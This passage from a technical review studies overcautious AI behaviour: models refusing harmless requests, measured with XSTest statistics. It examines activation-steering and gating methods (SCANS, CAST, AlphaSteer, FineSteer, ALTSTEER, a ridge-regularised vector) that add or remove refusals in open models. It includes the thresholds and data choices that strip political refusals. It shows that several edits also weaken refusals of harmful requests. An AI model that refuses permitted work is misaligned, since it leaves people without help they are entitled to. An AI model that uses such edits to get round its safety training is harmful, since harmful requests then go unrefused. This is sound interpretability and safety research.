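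An edit can appear to reduce refusals because it makes the model's output incoherent. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the direction of a refusal feature to the activations of Qwen3-4B, which raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 3.2% to 51.6%. When they added a randomly chosen feature instead, refusals of XSTest's harmful questions fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. They attribute this fall to general disruption of the model, and because they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, garbled text would have counted as a non-refusal. Anyone who weakens a feature and sees fewer false refusals should therefore read the answers and compare the result with the effect of a random feature.

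### How the autoencoder's training shapes its features

The features available to an editor depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two autoencoders for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features. Both were trained on 400 million tokens, one on general web text and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The paper then tested how well each could rebuild the model's difference-in-means refusal direction from as few features as possible. A single feature from the conversation-trained autoencoder rebuilt it better than 32 features from the web-trained one.

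The features also differed in meaning. In the conversation-trained autoencoder, the feature closest to the refusal direction was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web-trained autoencoder was often active on words such as "bomb", wherever they appeared. Damping that feature to reduce false refusals could also affect how the model discusses chemistry or history. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

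This may have limited the other studies. About 86% of O'Brien and colleagues' training examples were web text, and He and colleagues used only educational web pages.

A larger autoencoder might have room for rarer and more specific features, as O'Brien and colleagues hope. However, in He and colleagues' tests on the outputs of attention blocks, an autoencoder with about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently than one with 16,000. They suspect that the larger one split stable features into less consistent pieces. If a refusal feature were split this way, damping one piece would leave the others active.

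The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features shared just 30% of them when only the random seed differed. A refusal feature found in one autoencoder may have no exact match in another, so an editor who retrains the autoencoder has to find the feature again and repeat the tests for side effects.

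## Edits that act only on some requests

Most of the edits described so far apply to every request. A gate limits an edit to some requests by computing a number from the model's activation and applying the edit only if that number falls on one side of a threshold. In its simplest form, a gated edit changes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, g(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v},$$

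where $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets its strength and $g(\mathbf{x})$ is the gate, which equals 1 if the edit applies and 0 if it doesn't. When the gate is 0, the model runs exactly as it did before, so the edit can't do any harm on that request.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose a gate wrongly applies the edit to a fraction $f$ of ordinary requests, and the edit lowers the model's score on those requests by $c$ points. The average score on ordinary requests then falls by $f \times c$. If the gate wrongly applies the edit to 2% of requests and the edit lowers the score on them by 10 points, the average falls by $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ points. Without a gate, the same edit would lower the average by 10 points.

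A loss of 0.2 points is 2 questions in 1,000, which a benchmark could easily miss. The loss could still matter if the gate's errors are concentrated in one subject. If they all fall on a subject that makes up 4% of requests, the gate fires on half the requests about that subject, and the score there drops by 5 points.

Pseudo-harmful requests are also rare, perhaps 1,000 in every 100,000. A gate that wrongly fires on 2% of ordinary requests would apply the edit to about 1,980 of the other 99,000. Even if the gate caught every pseudo-harmful request, about two thirds of the requests it fired on would be ordinary. A very damaging edit is therefore still unsafe to use with a gate.

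Most gated methods are meant to make a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Of the five methods below, only SCANS is meant to remove false refusals. The other four are useful mainly as evidence of how well a gate can keep an edit from affecting harmless requests.

### SCANS: a direction for each request

SCANS adds or subtracts a refusal vector depending on whether a request seems harmful. To judge this, Cao and colleagues append a positive word such as "Sure" to the request and record how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. The change should differ between harmful and harmless requests, because "Sure" leads into a helpful answer after a harmless request but towards an answer that safety training discourages after a harmful one.

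They average this change over known harmful requests to get a reference direction for each layer. A new request's score $s$ is the cosine similarity between its own change and the reference, averaged over layers. The edit is then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sigma\,\alpha\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s < T \\ +1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal vector and $T$ is the threshold. The method needs very little data: 64 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones.

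Since $\sigma$ is never zero, SCANS can lose points on MMLU even if it classifies every request correctly. Adding a third option, $\sigma = 0$ for requests the model is not about to refuse, might avoid many of these losses.

However, steering in both directions can reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing refusals of harmful ones, which an edit that only weakens refusal could not do. In Llama 3 8B, SCANS reduced refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 13.6% to 4.0% and raised refusals of harmful ones from 90.0% to 95.6%. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals of harmless questions fell from 19.2% to 10.4% and refusals of harmful ones rose from 80.0% to 91.1%. Refusals of harmless questions fell less in Qwen1.5 32B, from 18.8% to 14.4%.

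The results depend heavily on the threshold. Cao and colleagues varied it in Llama 2 7B. Before the edit, the model refused 58% of the harmless XSTest questions and all of the harmful requests. AdvBench, in the last column, is a set of openly harmful requests.

| Threshold $T$ | Harmless XSTest refused | Harmful XSTest refused | AdvBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% | 99.1% |
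| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 more than triples the false refusals, and raising it to 0.80 makes the model stop refusing another 22% of XSTest's harmful questions. At 0.60, the edited model makes more false refusals than the original. The AdvBench column hardly changes, so a developer who tested only openly harmful requests would not notice that 0.80 is too high. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 from this comparison, which uses the same tests as their main results, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new requests.

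The classifier's own mistakes could explain most of the remaining errors. Its published precision and recall on XSTest imply that it misjudged about 27 of the 250 harmless questions and 10 of the 200 harmful ones. At the chosen threshold, the steered model refused 23 harmless questions and failed to refuse 13 harmful ones. When Cao and colleagues used GPT-4, a far larger model, as the classifier, it also misjudged about 27 of the harmless questions.

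### Conditional activation steering: a vector for the condition

In conditional activation steering, or CAST, one vector changes the model's behaviour and another determines when to apply it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed it mainly to add refusals. The gate measures how much of the activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along a condition vector $\mathbf{c}$, which represents a type of request, such as harmful ones:

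$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(\mathbf{x}, \operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{x}) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{x}$ is the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{c}$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. If $\mathbf{c} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, the projection is $(3, 0)$ and the cosine is 0.6, so the gate fires at a threshold of 0.5. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a non-linear function.)

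In some models, the gate has to fire when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, which is based on Llama 3, it fires when the similarity at layer 7 is under 0.048. This rule may be risky on unfamiliar text, because any activation with almost no component along $\mathbf{c}$ would trigger the gate, whether or not the request is harmful.

Lee and colleagues made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories and as many ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public dataset. They made the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers. They then used an automated search to find the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate should fire above or below that threshold. The search has to be repeated for each model, since useful thresholds were below 0.1 in Hermes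 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr, another open model.

In the seven models tested, which had between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters, the refusal vector raised refusals of harmless requests by 45 to 96 percentage points without the gate and by 0.2 to 6.6 points with it. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gated vector still raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, compared with 98.0% without the gate.

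These rates also give an estimate of how often the gate fired. In Hermes 2 Pro, the ungated vector raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 90.8 percentage points and the gated one raised it by 1.4, so the gate probably fired on about 1.5% of harmless requests. The same calculation gives about 81% for harmful requests. For Zephyr, the estimates are 7% for harmless requests and 83% for harmful ones.

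The harmless test requests came from Alpaca, as did the harmless training requests, and few of them would have looked harmful. The main experiments measured refusals, not knowledge or reasoning. They show that a gate can separate ordinary requests from harmful ones when both resemble its training data. CAST can also remove refusals by subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this for whole categories of request, but not for pseudo-harmful requests.

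### AlphaSteer: a matrix that is nearly zero on harmless requests

*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes another method for adding refusals, which has no threshold. It learns a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ and changes the activation to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{x}.$$

Training makes $\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{x}$ close to the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ for harmful requests. For harmless requests, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{x}$ stays near zero because a null-space constraint like AlphaEdit's restricts the matrix $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ to directions in which harmless activations have almost no component.

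Using a matrix to push only harmful activations towards refusal works well if harmful and harmless activations lie far apart. It may not work well for requests in between, and pseudo-harmful requests are the most likely to fall there. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, an activation that is a mixture of 60% harmful and 40% harmless gets about 60% of the push towards refusal. Reducing that partial push to zero would require an additional step, such as a threshold.

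AlphaSteer also needs a large sample of harmless requests. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions that used 12,000 and 2,000 general requests. With 12,000 requests, Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rate on harmless XSTest questions fell only from 96.4% to 95.7%, and its GSM8K score only from 97% to 95%. With 2,000 requests, they fell to 70.4% and 55%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller sample reduced XSTest compliance from 92.8% to 60.0% but did not lower the GSM8K score.

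The damage may also depend on the strength of the edit, since any small push that remains on harmless requests grows in proportion to it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varied the strength and measured MMLU scores in three models. It reports that AlphaSteer lowered the score most in Qwen2.5 7B, the model that had lost little in Weng and colleagues' test of the full version. Its own method computes one number for each token and scales the steering by it, which gave a better trade-off in all three models. An editor can also see from these numbers which tokens caused the steering, which would help explain a wrong decision.

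### FineSteer: separating when to steer from how

Weng and colleagues divide steering into deciding when to steer and choosing which vector to use. They built FineSteer to make models refuse disguised harmful requests and answer more truthfully.

The gate starts from examples of requests that need steering. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which data vary most, gives a small set of directions that these examples share. If the columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are these directions and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation of the examples, the score of a new request is

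$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{V}^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}.$$

The score is the share of the squared length of $\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}$ that lies along the shared directions, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average. For example, if $\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu} = (3, 4)$ and the only shared direction is $(1, 0)$, the score is $9/25 = 0.36$.

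The editor can set the threshold so that 95% of the examples score above it, which requires no data on ordinary requests. In their main experiments, however, Weng and colleagues also used general requests and trained a soft gate, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and so steers weakly in doubtful cases.

FineSteer compares the activations for preferred and undesired answers to the same requests, groups the differences into clusters, and uses the centre of each cluster as a steering vector. For each new request, a small trained network mixes these vectors and adds a correction.

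In an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, steering reduced the GSM8K score from 97% to 34% without the gate, but only to 95% with it. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced the tailored vectors with one fixed vector, the score was 94%, so the gate prevented nearly all of the loss. Losing 2 points instead of 63 is consistent with the gate applying the full edit to about 3% of the questions.

FineSteer also needed less data than AlphaSteer. With only 2,000 general requests, Qwen2.5 still answered 95.5% of the harmless XSTest questions and scored 94% on GSM8K. All the mathematics scores in this study are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test. Differences of a few points between the two methods could therefore be due to chance. The study also tested only small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

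### Gates that fire on mathematics

A gate can fail badly on text that differs from its training data. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested CAST on mathematics problems. CAST reduced Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 74.6% to 0.4% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 82.9% to 1.1%. When a gate doesn't fire, the model's answer stays the same, so CAST's gate must have fired on at least 98% of the problems each model had previously solved.

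Kwon and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CAST is very sensitive to its settings, so a better choice of layer and threshold might have avoided the collapse. But Kwon and colleagues chose them with CAST's own search procedure, and an editor who followed that procedure would have had no warning of the collapse. Adding mathematics and code to the harmless training requests would be a sensible precaution.

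ALTSTEER itself changes how a model refuses, so that after declining a harmful request it goes on to suggest a safe alternative. Its gate measures how far the activation points towards refusal. At each of the model's $L$ layers, it computes the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt, $\mathbf{x}_l$, and that layer's refusal vector, $\mathbf{r}_l$, then takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos(\mathbf{x}_l, \mathbf{r}_l).$$

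The gate fires if $s$ is above zero. The refusal vectors come from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, using a sample of 2,500 examples. This comparison keeps the subject of the request from dominating the vectors.

This gate had almost no effect on mathematics. The published precision and recall imply that it fired on about 2% of harmless requests in Llama 3.1 and 0.6% in Qwen2.5. Averaging over layers greatly reduced these errors, since a gate that used only one layer fired on about 20% of harmless requests in Llama 3.1 and on all of them in Qwen2.5.

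The threshold of zero needs no tuning, but small changes to it would cause many errors. In Qwen2.5, lowering it to −0.1 would make the gate fire on about 90% of harmless requests, while raising it to 0.2 would make it miss 99% of harmful ones. The method worked less well on Mistral 7B, where compliance with harmless XSTest questions fell from 99.2% to 95.6% and the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 9.8% to 7.4%.

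The table compares the five methods on Llama models. Cao and colleagues measured the results for SCANS, Weng and colleagues those for AlphaSteer and FineSteer, and Kwon and colleagues the other two. Each pair of numbers gives the result before and after the edit.

| Method | Purpose | Model | Harmless XSTest answered | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCANS | Remove false refusals | Llama 2 7B | 42.0% → 90.8% | MMLU 47.2 → 40.5 |
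| CAST | Add refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6% → 87.6% | GSM8K 74.6 → 0.4 |
| AlphaSteer | Add refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% → 88.0% | GSM8K 87 → 91 |
| FineSteer | Add refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% → 90.6% | GSM8K 87 → 89 |
| ALTSTEER | Reshape refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6% → 93.6% | GSM8K 74.6 → 74.3 |

Of the methods here, only SCANS reduced false refusals, and only SCANS steers every request. The newer gates preserve general capability much better, but they weren't designed to reduce false refusals, and three of the four slightly increased them in this model.

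### Telling pseudo-harmful requests from harmful ones

A gate can distinguish harmful requests from arithmetic more easily than from pseudo-harmful requests, which are harmless but look harmful. Kwon and colleagues also tested SafeSwitch, a method that adds refusals when a classifier trained on the model's activations predicts an unsafe answer. In Llama 3.1, it barely lowered the GSM8K score, from 74.6% to 73.8%, but it reduced compliance with harmless XSTest questions from 93.6% to 78.8%. The gate evidently classified arithmetic as harmless but misclassified many pseudo-harmful requests as harmful.

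A low average error rate can hide this confusion. The proportions in Kwon and colleagues' results fit a test set of XSTest and the two mathematics tests, which together contain about 2,070 harmless questions. ALTSTEER's error rate of about 2.1% in Llama 3.1 would then be about 44 questions. If all of them were among XSTest's 250 pseudo-harmful requests, the gate would fire on about 18% of those requests.

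To remove false refusals, a gate has to detect both that the model is about to refuse and that the request is harmless. ALTSTEER's signal could help detect an upcoming refusal, which would let the edit skip recipes and arithmetic. It can't help much with detecting whether the request is harmless, because an activation points towards refusal in both true and false refusals. FineSteer's gate would have a similar problem if an editor trained it only on falsely refused requests, without harmful requests as counterexamples. Harmful requests probably share many of the same directions, so the gate would fire on them too.

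The second question is the one the model already got wrong. If the model can't tell that a request is harmless, a gate that uses the model's activations may not be able to either. Zhao and colleagues' classifier partly answers this objection, since it used the model's activations and still recognised most falsely refused requests as harmless. In Llama 3, however, a gate based on this classifier would miss about a fifth of those requests.

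The same classifier also mistook many harmful requests for harmless ones when Kwon and colleagues built it from one set of harmful requests and applied it to two others. These errors are a safety problem for a method that removes refusals, because it could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, whereas a method that adds refusals would only fail to add some.

### When the gate is wrong

If CAST's gate misses a harmful request, the model behaves as it did before the edit and may still refuse. But when a gate that removes refusals mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the edit pushes the model to answer. If the gate makes this mistake on a fraction $m$ of harmful requests, and the edit makes the model answer a fraction $d$ of those, compliance with harmful requests rises by about $m \times d$. SCANS's classifier misjudged about 5% of XSTest's harmful questions. With an edit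 that always prevents refusal, that error rate would raise compliance with harmful requests by about 5 percentage points.

The editor can reduce $m$ by making the gate more cautious, but this leaves more false refusals in place, as the threshold table for SCANS shows. The editor can also reduce $d$ by combining the gate with a narrower edit. When Wang, Hu and colleagues applied orthogonalised ablation to every request, it raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with plain harmful requests by only 0.8 points. Behind a gate that wrongly fires on 5% of harmful requests, the increase would be about 0.04 points if the gate's errors were independent of the edit's. But both kinds of error are most likely on borderline requests, so they may well overlap, and an editor would have to test the combination.

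A wrong decision can also affect the whole answer. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and steers every token of the answer if the condition holds. It has no second check to stop the steering if the answer turns out to be harmful. Earlier conversation can also affect the decision. When Kwon and colleagues put a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer before each harmful request, their gate fired on 89.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange.

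### Time and memory

Gates need little computation or memory. CAST's check is a single comparison at one layer, and its condition vector for Llama 3.1 8B contains only 4,096 numbers. AlphaSteer needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each layer it steers. At two bytes per number, each matrix takes up about 34 megabytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the model itself.

Weng and colleagues measured 40.43 milliseconds per token for FineSteer and 40.38 for AlphaSteer, but did not include the unsteered model in this comparison. Preparing FineSteer for Llama 3 8B took 113 seconds and 16.2 gigabytes of memory, while AlphaSteer took 70 seconds and 27.5 gigabytes.

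SCANS also delays the start of the answer, because it runs the request once with "Sure" appended to classify it, then again to produce the answer. Cao and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2% in average time per token, but the delay could be more noticeable when a request includes a long document and needs only a short answer.

The larger practical drawback may be maintenance. An operator can write an always-on ablation into the weights and run the model with any standard software, but a gate depends on the request, so the software has to read and change activations while the model runs. The operator also has to choose a new threshold for each new model and check it on every kind of text users are likely to send.

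## Edits aimed at one subject or category of refusal

A gate makes an edit selective by testing each request. An editor can also try to make the vector itself selective, so that the edit runs on every request but removes refusals on only one subject. Chinese politics is a useful test case because several Chinese developers train their models to avoid questions about it. Most of these questions are harmless, but the models still have to refuse harmful requests.

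In December 2025, García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to remove political refusals from Qwen3-Next-80B and two smaller Qwen models. They work for Multiverse Computing, which sells modified models and so has a commercial interest in the result.

### Counting evasions as refusals

Models often avoid political questions without apologising or declining. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, one model in the study describes New Year lanterns and dumplings and leaves out the protests. A search for stock refusal phrases would count this as an answer.

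A model can evade questions without refusing any of them. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several Qwen models 16 political questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But a judging model gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for repeating the official line.

García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore used a judging model too, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their guidelines for it describe twelve kinds of refusal, including vagueness, feigned ignorance, moral lectures and official talking points. For each question, the Qwen model writes five answers, and the judge labels each one $z_k = +1$ for a refusal or $z_k = -1$ for a real answer. The question's refusal score is

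$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k z_k,$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one and are larger for answers that the model considers more probable. With equal weights, four refusals and one real answer give a score of 0.6. A question counts as refused if its score is above zero.

Nonsense also counts as a refusal under the guidelines, so an edit can't appear to succeed by making the model incoherent. But a garbled answer to a harmful request then counts as a true refusal, which could make an edit look safer than it is.

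Judging models may also label answers as evasive when people would not. Frank found that three such models, including a larger version of GPT-OSS, flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. The political refusal rates that García-Ferrero and colleagues reported may therefore be too high, both before and after the edit. They also used the same judge to build the vector, choose the settings and measure the result, so the edit may partly fit the judge's mistakes.

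### The ridge-regularised vector

A difference-in-means vector treats every average difference between refused and answered requests alike, even if answered requests already differ widely among themselves in the same respect. García-Ferrero and colleagues' ridge-regularised vector discounts such differences:

$$\mathbf{v} \propto (\boldsymbol{\Sigma} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}}).$$

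The two $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ terms are the average activations of refused and answered requests. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ measures how much the activations of answered requests vary in each direction, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

Suppose the averages differ by 3 along each of two directions. Answered requests have a variance of 9 along the first direction, perhaps because it reflects their subject, and a variance of 1 along the second. A difference of 3 is therefore ordinary along the first direction but unusual along the second. Dividing each difference by the variance along its direction gives about $(0.33, 3)$, so the vector points almost entirely along the second direction.

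The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.01, prevents division by numbers close to zero. For a direction with a measured variance of 0.0001, it reduces the factor that multiplies the difference from 10,000 to about 100.

The researchers also tested a weighted version, which counts clear refusals and clear answers more than doubtful ones. It measures all activations relative to the average activation for borderline requests.

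### Choosing settings that disturb answered requests least

An automated search then chooses how many layers to steer and how strongly. For each combination, it measures how far the edit lowers the refusal score on sensitive questions kept aside for this purpose. It also takes 128 requests that the model already answered and measures how much the edit changes the probability of those answers:

$$L = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\left|\log p'_i - \log p_i\right|,$$

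where $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the average probabilities per token (geometric means) before and after the edit. Among the settings that remove enough refusals, the search picks the one with the smallest $L$.

This check covers whole answers, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues' KL divergence filter covers only the first token. However, averaging over tokens can hide a serious error. If the edit lowers the probability of one digit in a 200-token calculation from 90% to 1% and changes nothing else, the average log-probability falls by only 0.02.

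For the 80-billion-parameter model, the search selected a weak push at 16 layers. The edit has no gate, so it applies to every token the model generates, whatever the request.

### What the edit removed and what it cost

The table gives the results for all three models before and after the edit, which used the weighted ridge vector. The "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the "Instruct" model answers directly. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

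| Measure (%) | 80B Thinking | 4B Thinking | 4B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 92.35 → 23.82 | 81.47 → 34.71 | 89.12 → 32.65 |
| JailbreakBench requests refused | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| GSM8K | 96.66 → 96.13 | 95.00 → 95.07 | 93.40 → 93.63 |
| HumanEval | 95.73 → 93.90 | 87.20 → 86.59 | 73.78 → 73.17 |
| IFEval | 88.54 → 88.54 | 85.77 → 87.99 | 83.92 → 83.36 |
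| MMLU-Pro engineering | 76.88 → 67.70 | 66.77 → 66.15 | 61.61 → 61.20 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 75.06 → 75.31 | 67.11 → 67.48 | 67.24 → 66.14 |
| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 72.95 → 69.54 | 55.31 → 57.11 | 58.72 → 59.32 |

The abstract describes the large model's general performance as "near-baseline", which is fair for arithmetic, instruction-following and health. On HumanEval, the edited model solves three fewer of the 164 programming problems, which could easily be due to chance.

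That is not a fair description of the engineering result, where the score fell by more than nine points. The engineering test has 969 questions, so the edited model got about 89 more wrong, a 40% increase in errors. Chance is very unlikely to produce a drop this large. García-Ferrero and colleagues report the loss in their results but not in the abstract.

The loss may extend to other subjects. To save time and computation, the researchers tested only three of MMLU-Pro's fourteen subjects, and the average score on those three fell by about four points. Physics and chemistry would be natural subjects to test next because, like engineering, they often require long calculations. The high GSM8K score is weak evidence against a wider loss because its school-level problems are much easier for this model.

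The edit may also have removed too many political refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered it reasonable to refuse 30–40% of the 340 test questions, because some could incite insurrection or encourage acts with severe legal consequences. The edited model refused 81 (23.82%). If their estimate is right, the model now answers at least 21 questions that it could reasonably have refused. They nevertheless describe this as bringing refusals down to "target levels".

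JailbreakBench would not reveal these losses, since it tests other kinds of harm. It is also small, so a model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests could plausibly answer up to about 5% of such requests in general. The result is good evidence that true refusals did not collapse, but it can't rule out a small loss.

### How the contrast data changed the best method

García-Ferrero and colleagues built their vectors from two sets of requests. The China-centric set has 579 sensitive questions and 562 ordinary ones about China. The extended set has 1,497 sensitive questions and 3,712 other requests, including code, mathematics and general conversation. They tried four kinds of vector with each set in the 80-billion-parameter model.

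| Contrast data | Vector | Political refusals | JailbreakBench refusals | MMLU-Pro engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no edit) | None | 92.35% | 99% | 76.88 |
| China-centric | Difference in means | 33.24% | 81% | 72.55 |
| China-centric | Ridge | 27.06% | 82% | 71.52 |
| China-centric | Weighted | 55.00% | 91% | 74.92 |
| China-centric | Weighted ridge | 47.35% | 90% | 73.37 |
| Extended | Difference in means | 58.82% | 92% | 74.72 |
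| Extended | Ridge | 67.07% | 86.87% | 70.79 |
| Extended | Weighted | 33.73% | 84% | 71.41 |
| Extended | Weighted ridge | 23.82% | 99% | 67.70 |

The unweighted vectors removed more political refusals with the China-centric set, while the weighted vectors removed more with the extended set. An editor who had tried only one set could easily have concluded that weighting always helps or always hurts.

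The researchers' explanation is that the China-centric set contains too few borderline requests to give the weighted methods a useful reference point. This is doubtful for the weighted ridge vector. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the average activation of borderline requests, it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other:

$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \mathbf{a}) - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}} - \mathbf{a}) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}}.$$

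In the published formulas, the reference point can then affect the vector only through $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, and none of the chosen settings uses it while the model runs. The weights themselves may matter more. Most of the vectors also differed in number of layers and edit strength, so few comparisons in the table isolate the effect of a single choice.

Ridge regularisation removed more political refusals in three of the four comparisons, but it lowered the engineering score in all four, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The score may have dropped because a ridge vector favours directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary, so the later layers receive activations further outside their usual range. For example, a push of 3 is one standard deviation along a direction with a variance of 9, but three along a direction with a variance of 1.

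Seven of the eight edits also weakened true refusals, and those that removed the most political refusals generally did the most damage. Only the weighted ridge vector from the extended set did not weaken true refusals, so the claim of full selectivity depends on a single run. The claim would be more convincing if the result held with a new sample of contrast data.

The run may be difficult to repeat exactly, because García-Ferrero and colleagues mention adding harmful requests from four other collections to the extended set, but their totals don't show how many they added or to which group. These details matter because a vector built from refusals of both political and harmful requests should weaken both kinds of refusal.

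The amount of contrast data can matter as much as its content. When Frank estimated a safety direction for Yi-1.5-9B from 8 pairs of requests, the cosine similarity between that direction and the political direction was 0.83, but it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions.

### How specific the vector is to its subject

García-Ferrero and colleagues also added the vector to see whether it would make the large model avoid politics. They tested the model on questions about politics worldwide, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, and on 100 general requests. The refusal rate for political questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with minimal effect on the general requests. It reached 72% with a modest increase in refusals of general requests. When they tried to make the model refuse every political question, it also refused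 most of the general requests.

The vector therefore affects politics more than other subjects, but only up to a certain strength. It also affects politics outside China, although the researchers took their sensitive questions from Chinese politics. Changing refusals on a narrower subject would probably require a more specific vector or a gate. The researchers suggest a gate for robust use.

### Whether larger models allow more selective edits

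García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that the edit preserved true refusals only in the large model because the representations of different kinds of refusal are further apart in larger models.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two small models have the same number of parameters, yet after the edit one refused 78% of harmful requests and the other only 55%. The model that refused 78% reasons before it answers, as the large model does. Reasoning may make refusals harder to change. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a written chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

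The large model also has a different architecture. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 3 billion, roughly as many as the small models do. If the large model does keep refusals further apart, the reason may be its total number of parameters, its architecture or its training.

The edit also used different settings, with a weak push at 16 layers in the large model and stronger pushes at two or four layers in the small ones. The large model's 99% was the best of eight results, one for each combination of vector and data, whereas the researchers reported only one combination for each small model. With the other seven combinations, the large model refused 81% to 92% of harmful requests, so its worst result was close to the small reasoning model's 78%.

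Frank's measurements also suggest that small models can represent political and safety refusals separately. In four of five models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, the political and safety directions were nearly perpendicular. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity was 0.93 at one layer with one set of political questions, but only 0.16 with a broader set.

Perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, and Frank didn't test the two 4-billion-parameter models that García-Ferrero and colleagues edited. A better test of the effect of size would apply the same edit to several models from one family that differ only in size, with the same search over vectors and data for each.

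### Answering is not the same as answering truthfully

García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't check whether the edited models' answers were true. In their guidelines, they count some well-known falsehoods as refusals but tell the judge to look for avoidance, not factual errors. An invented answer can therefore count as a success if it addresses the question.

In one of their sample answers about Tiananmen Square, the edited 80-billion-parameter model gives a detailed account of the protests and the army's attack, but it wrongly lists Chen Ziming among the notable victims. He survived the crackdown and died in 2014. The answer is far more informative than the original refusal, but a reader might also trust its invented details.

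Frank checked the answers for accuracy after weakening a political direction in four models. In three of them, no answer described the wrong event, and the share of fully accurate answers rose from 47% before the edit to 53% after it. Each condition had only 32 answers, so the difference is two answers.

The edit made the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, substitute other events, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, another 20% gave a wrong date, and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of these events along the same direction that triggers the censorship.

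The strength of the edit may also have contributed. Frank computed

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \alpha(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v},$$

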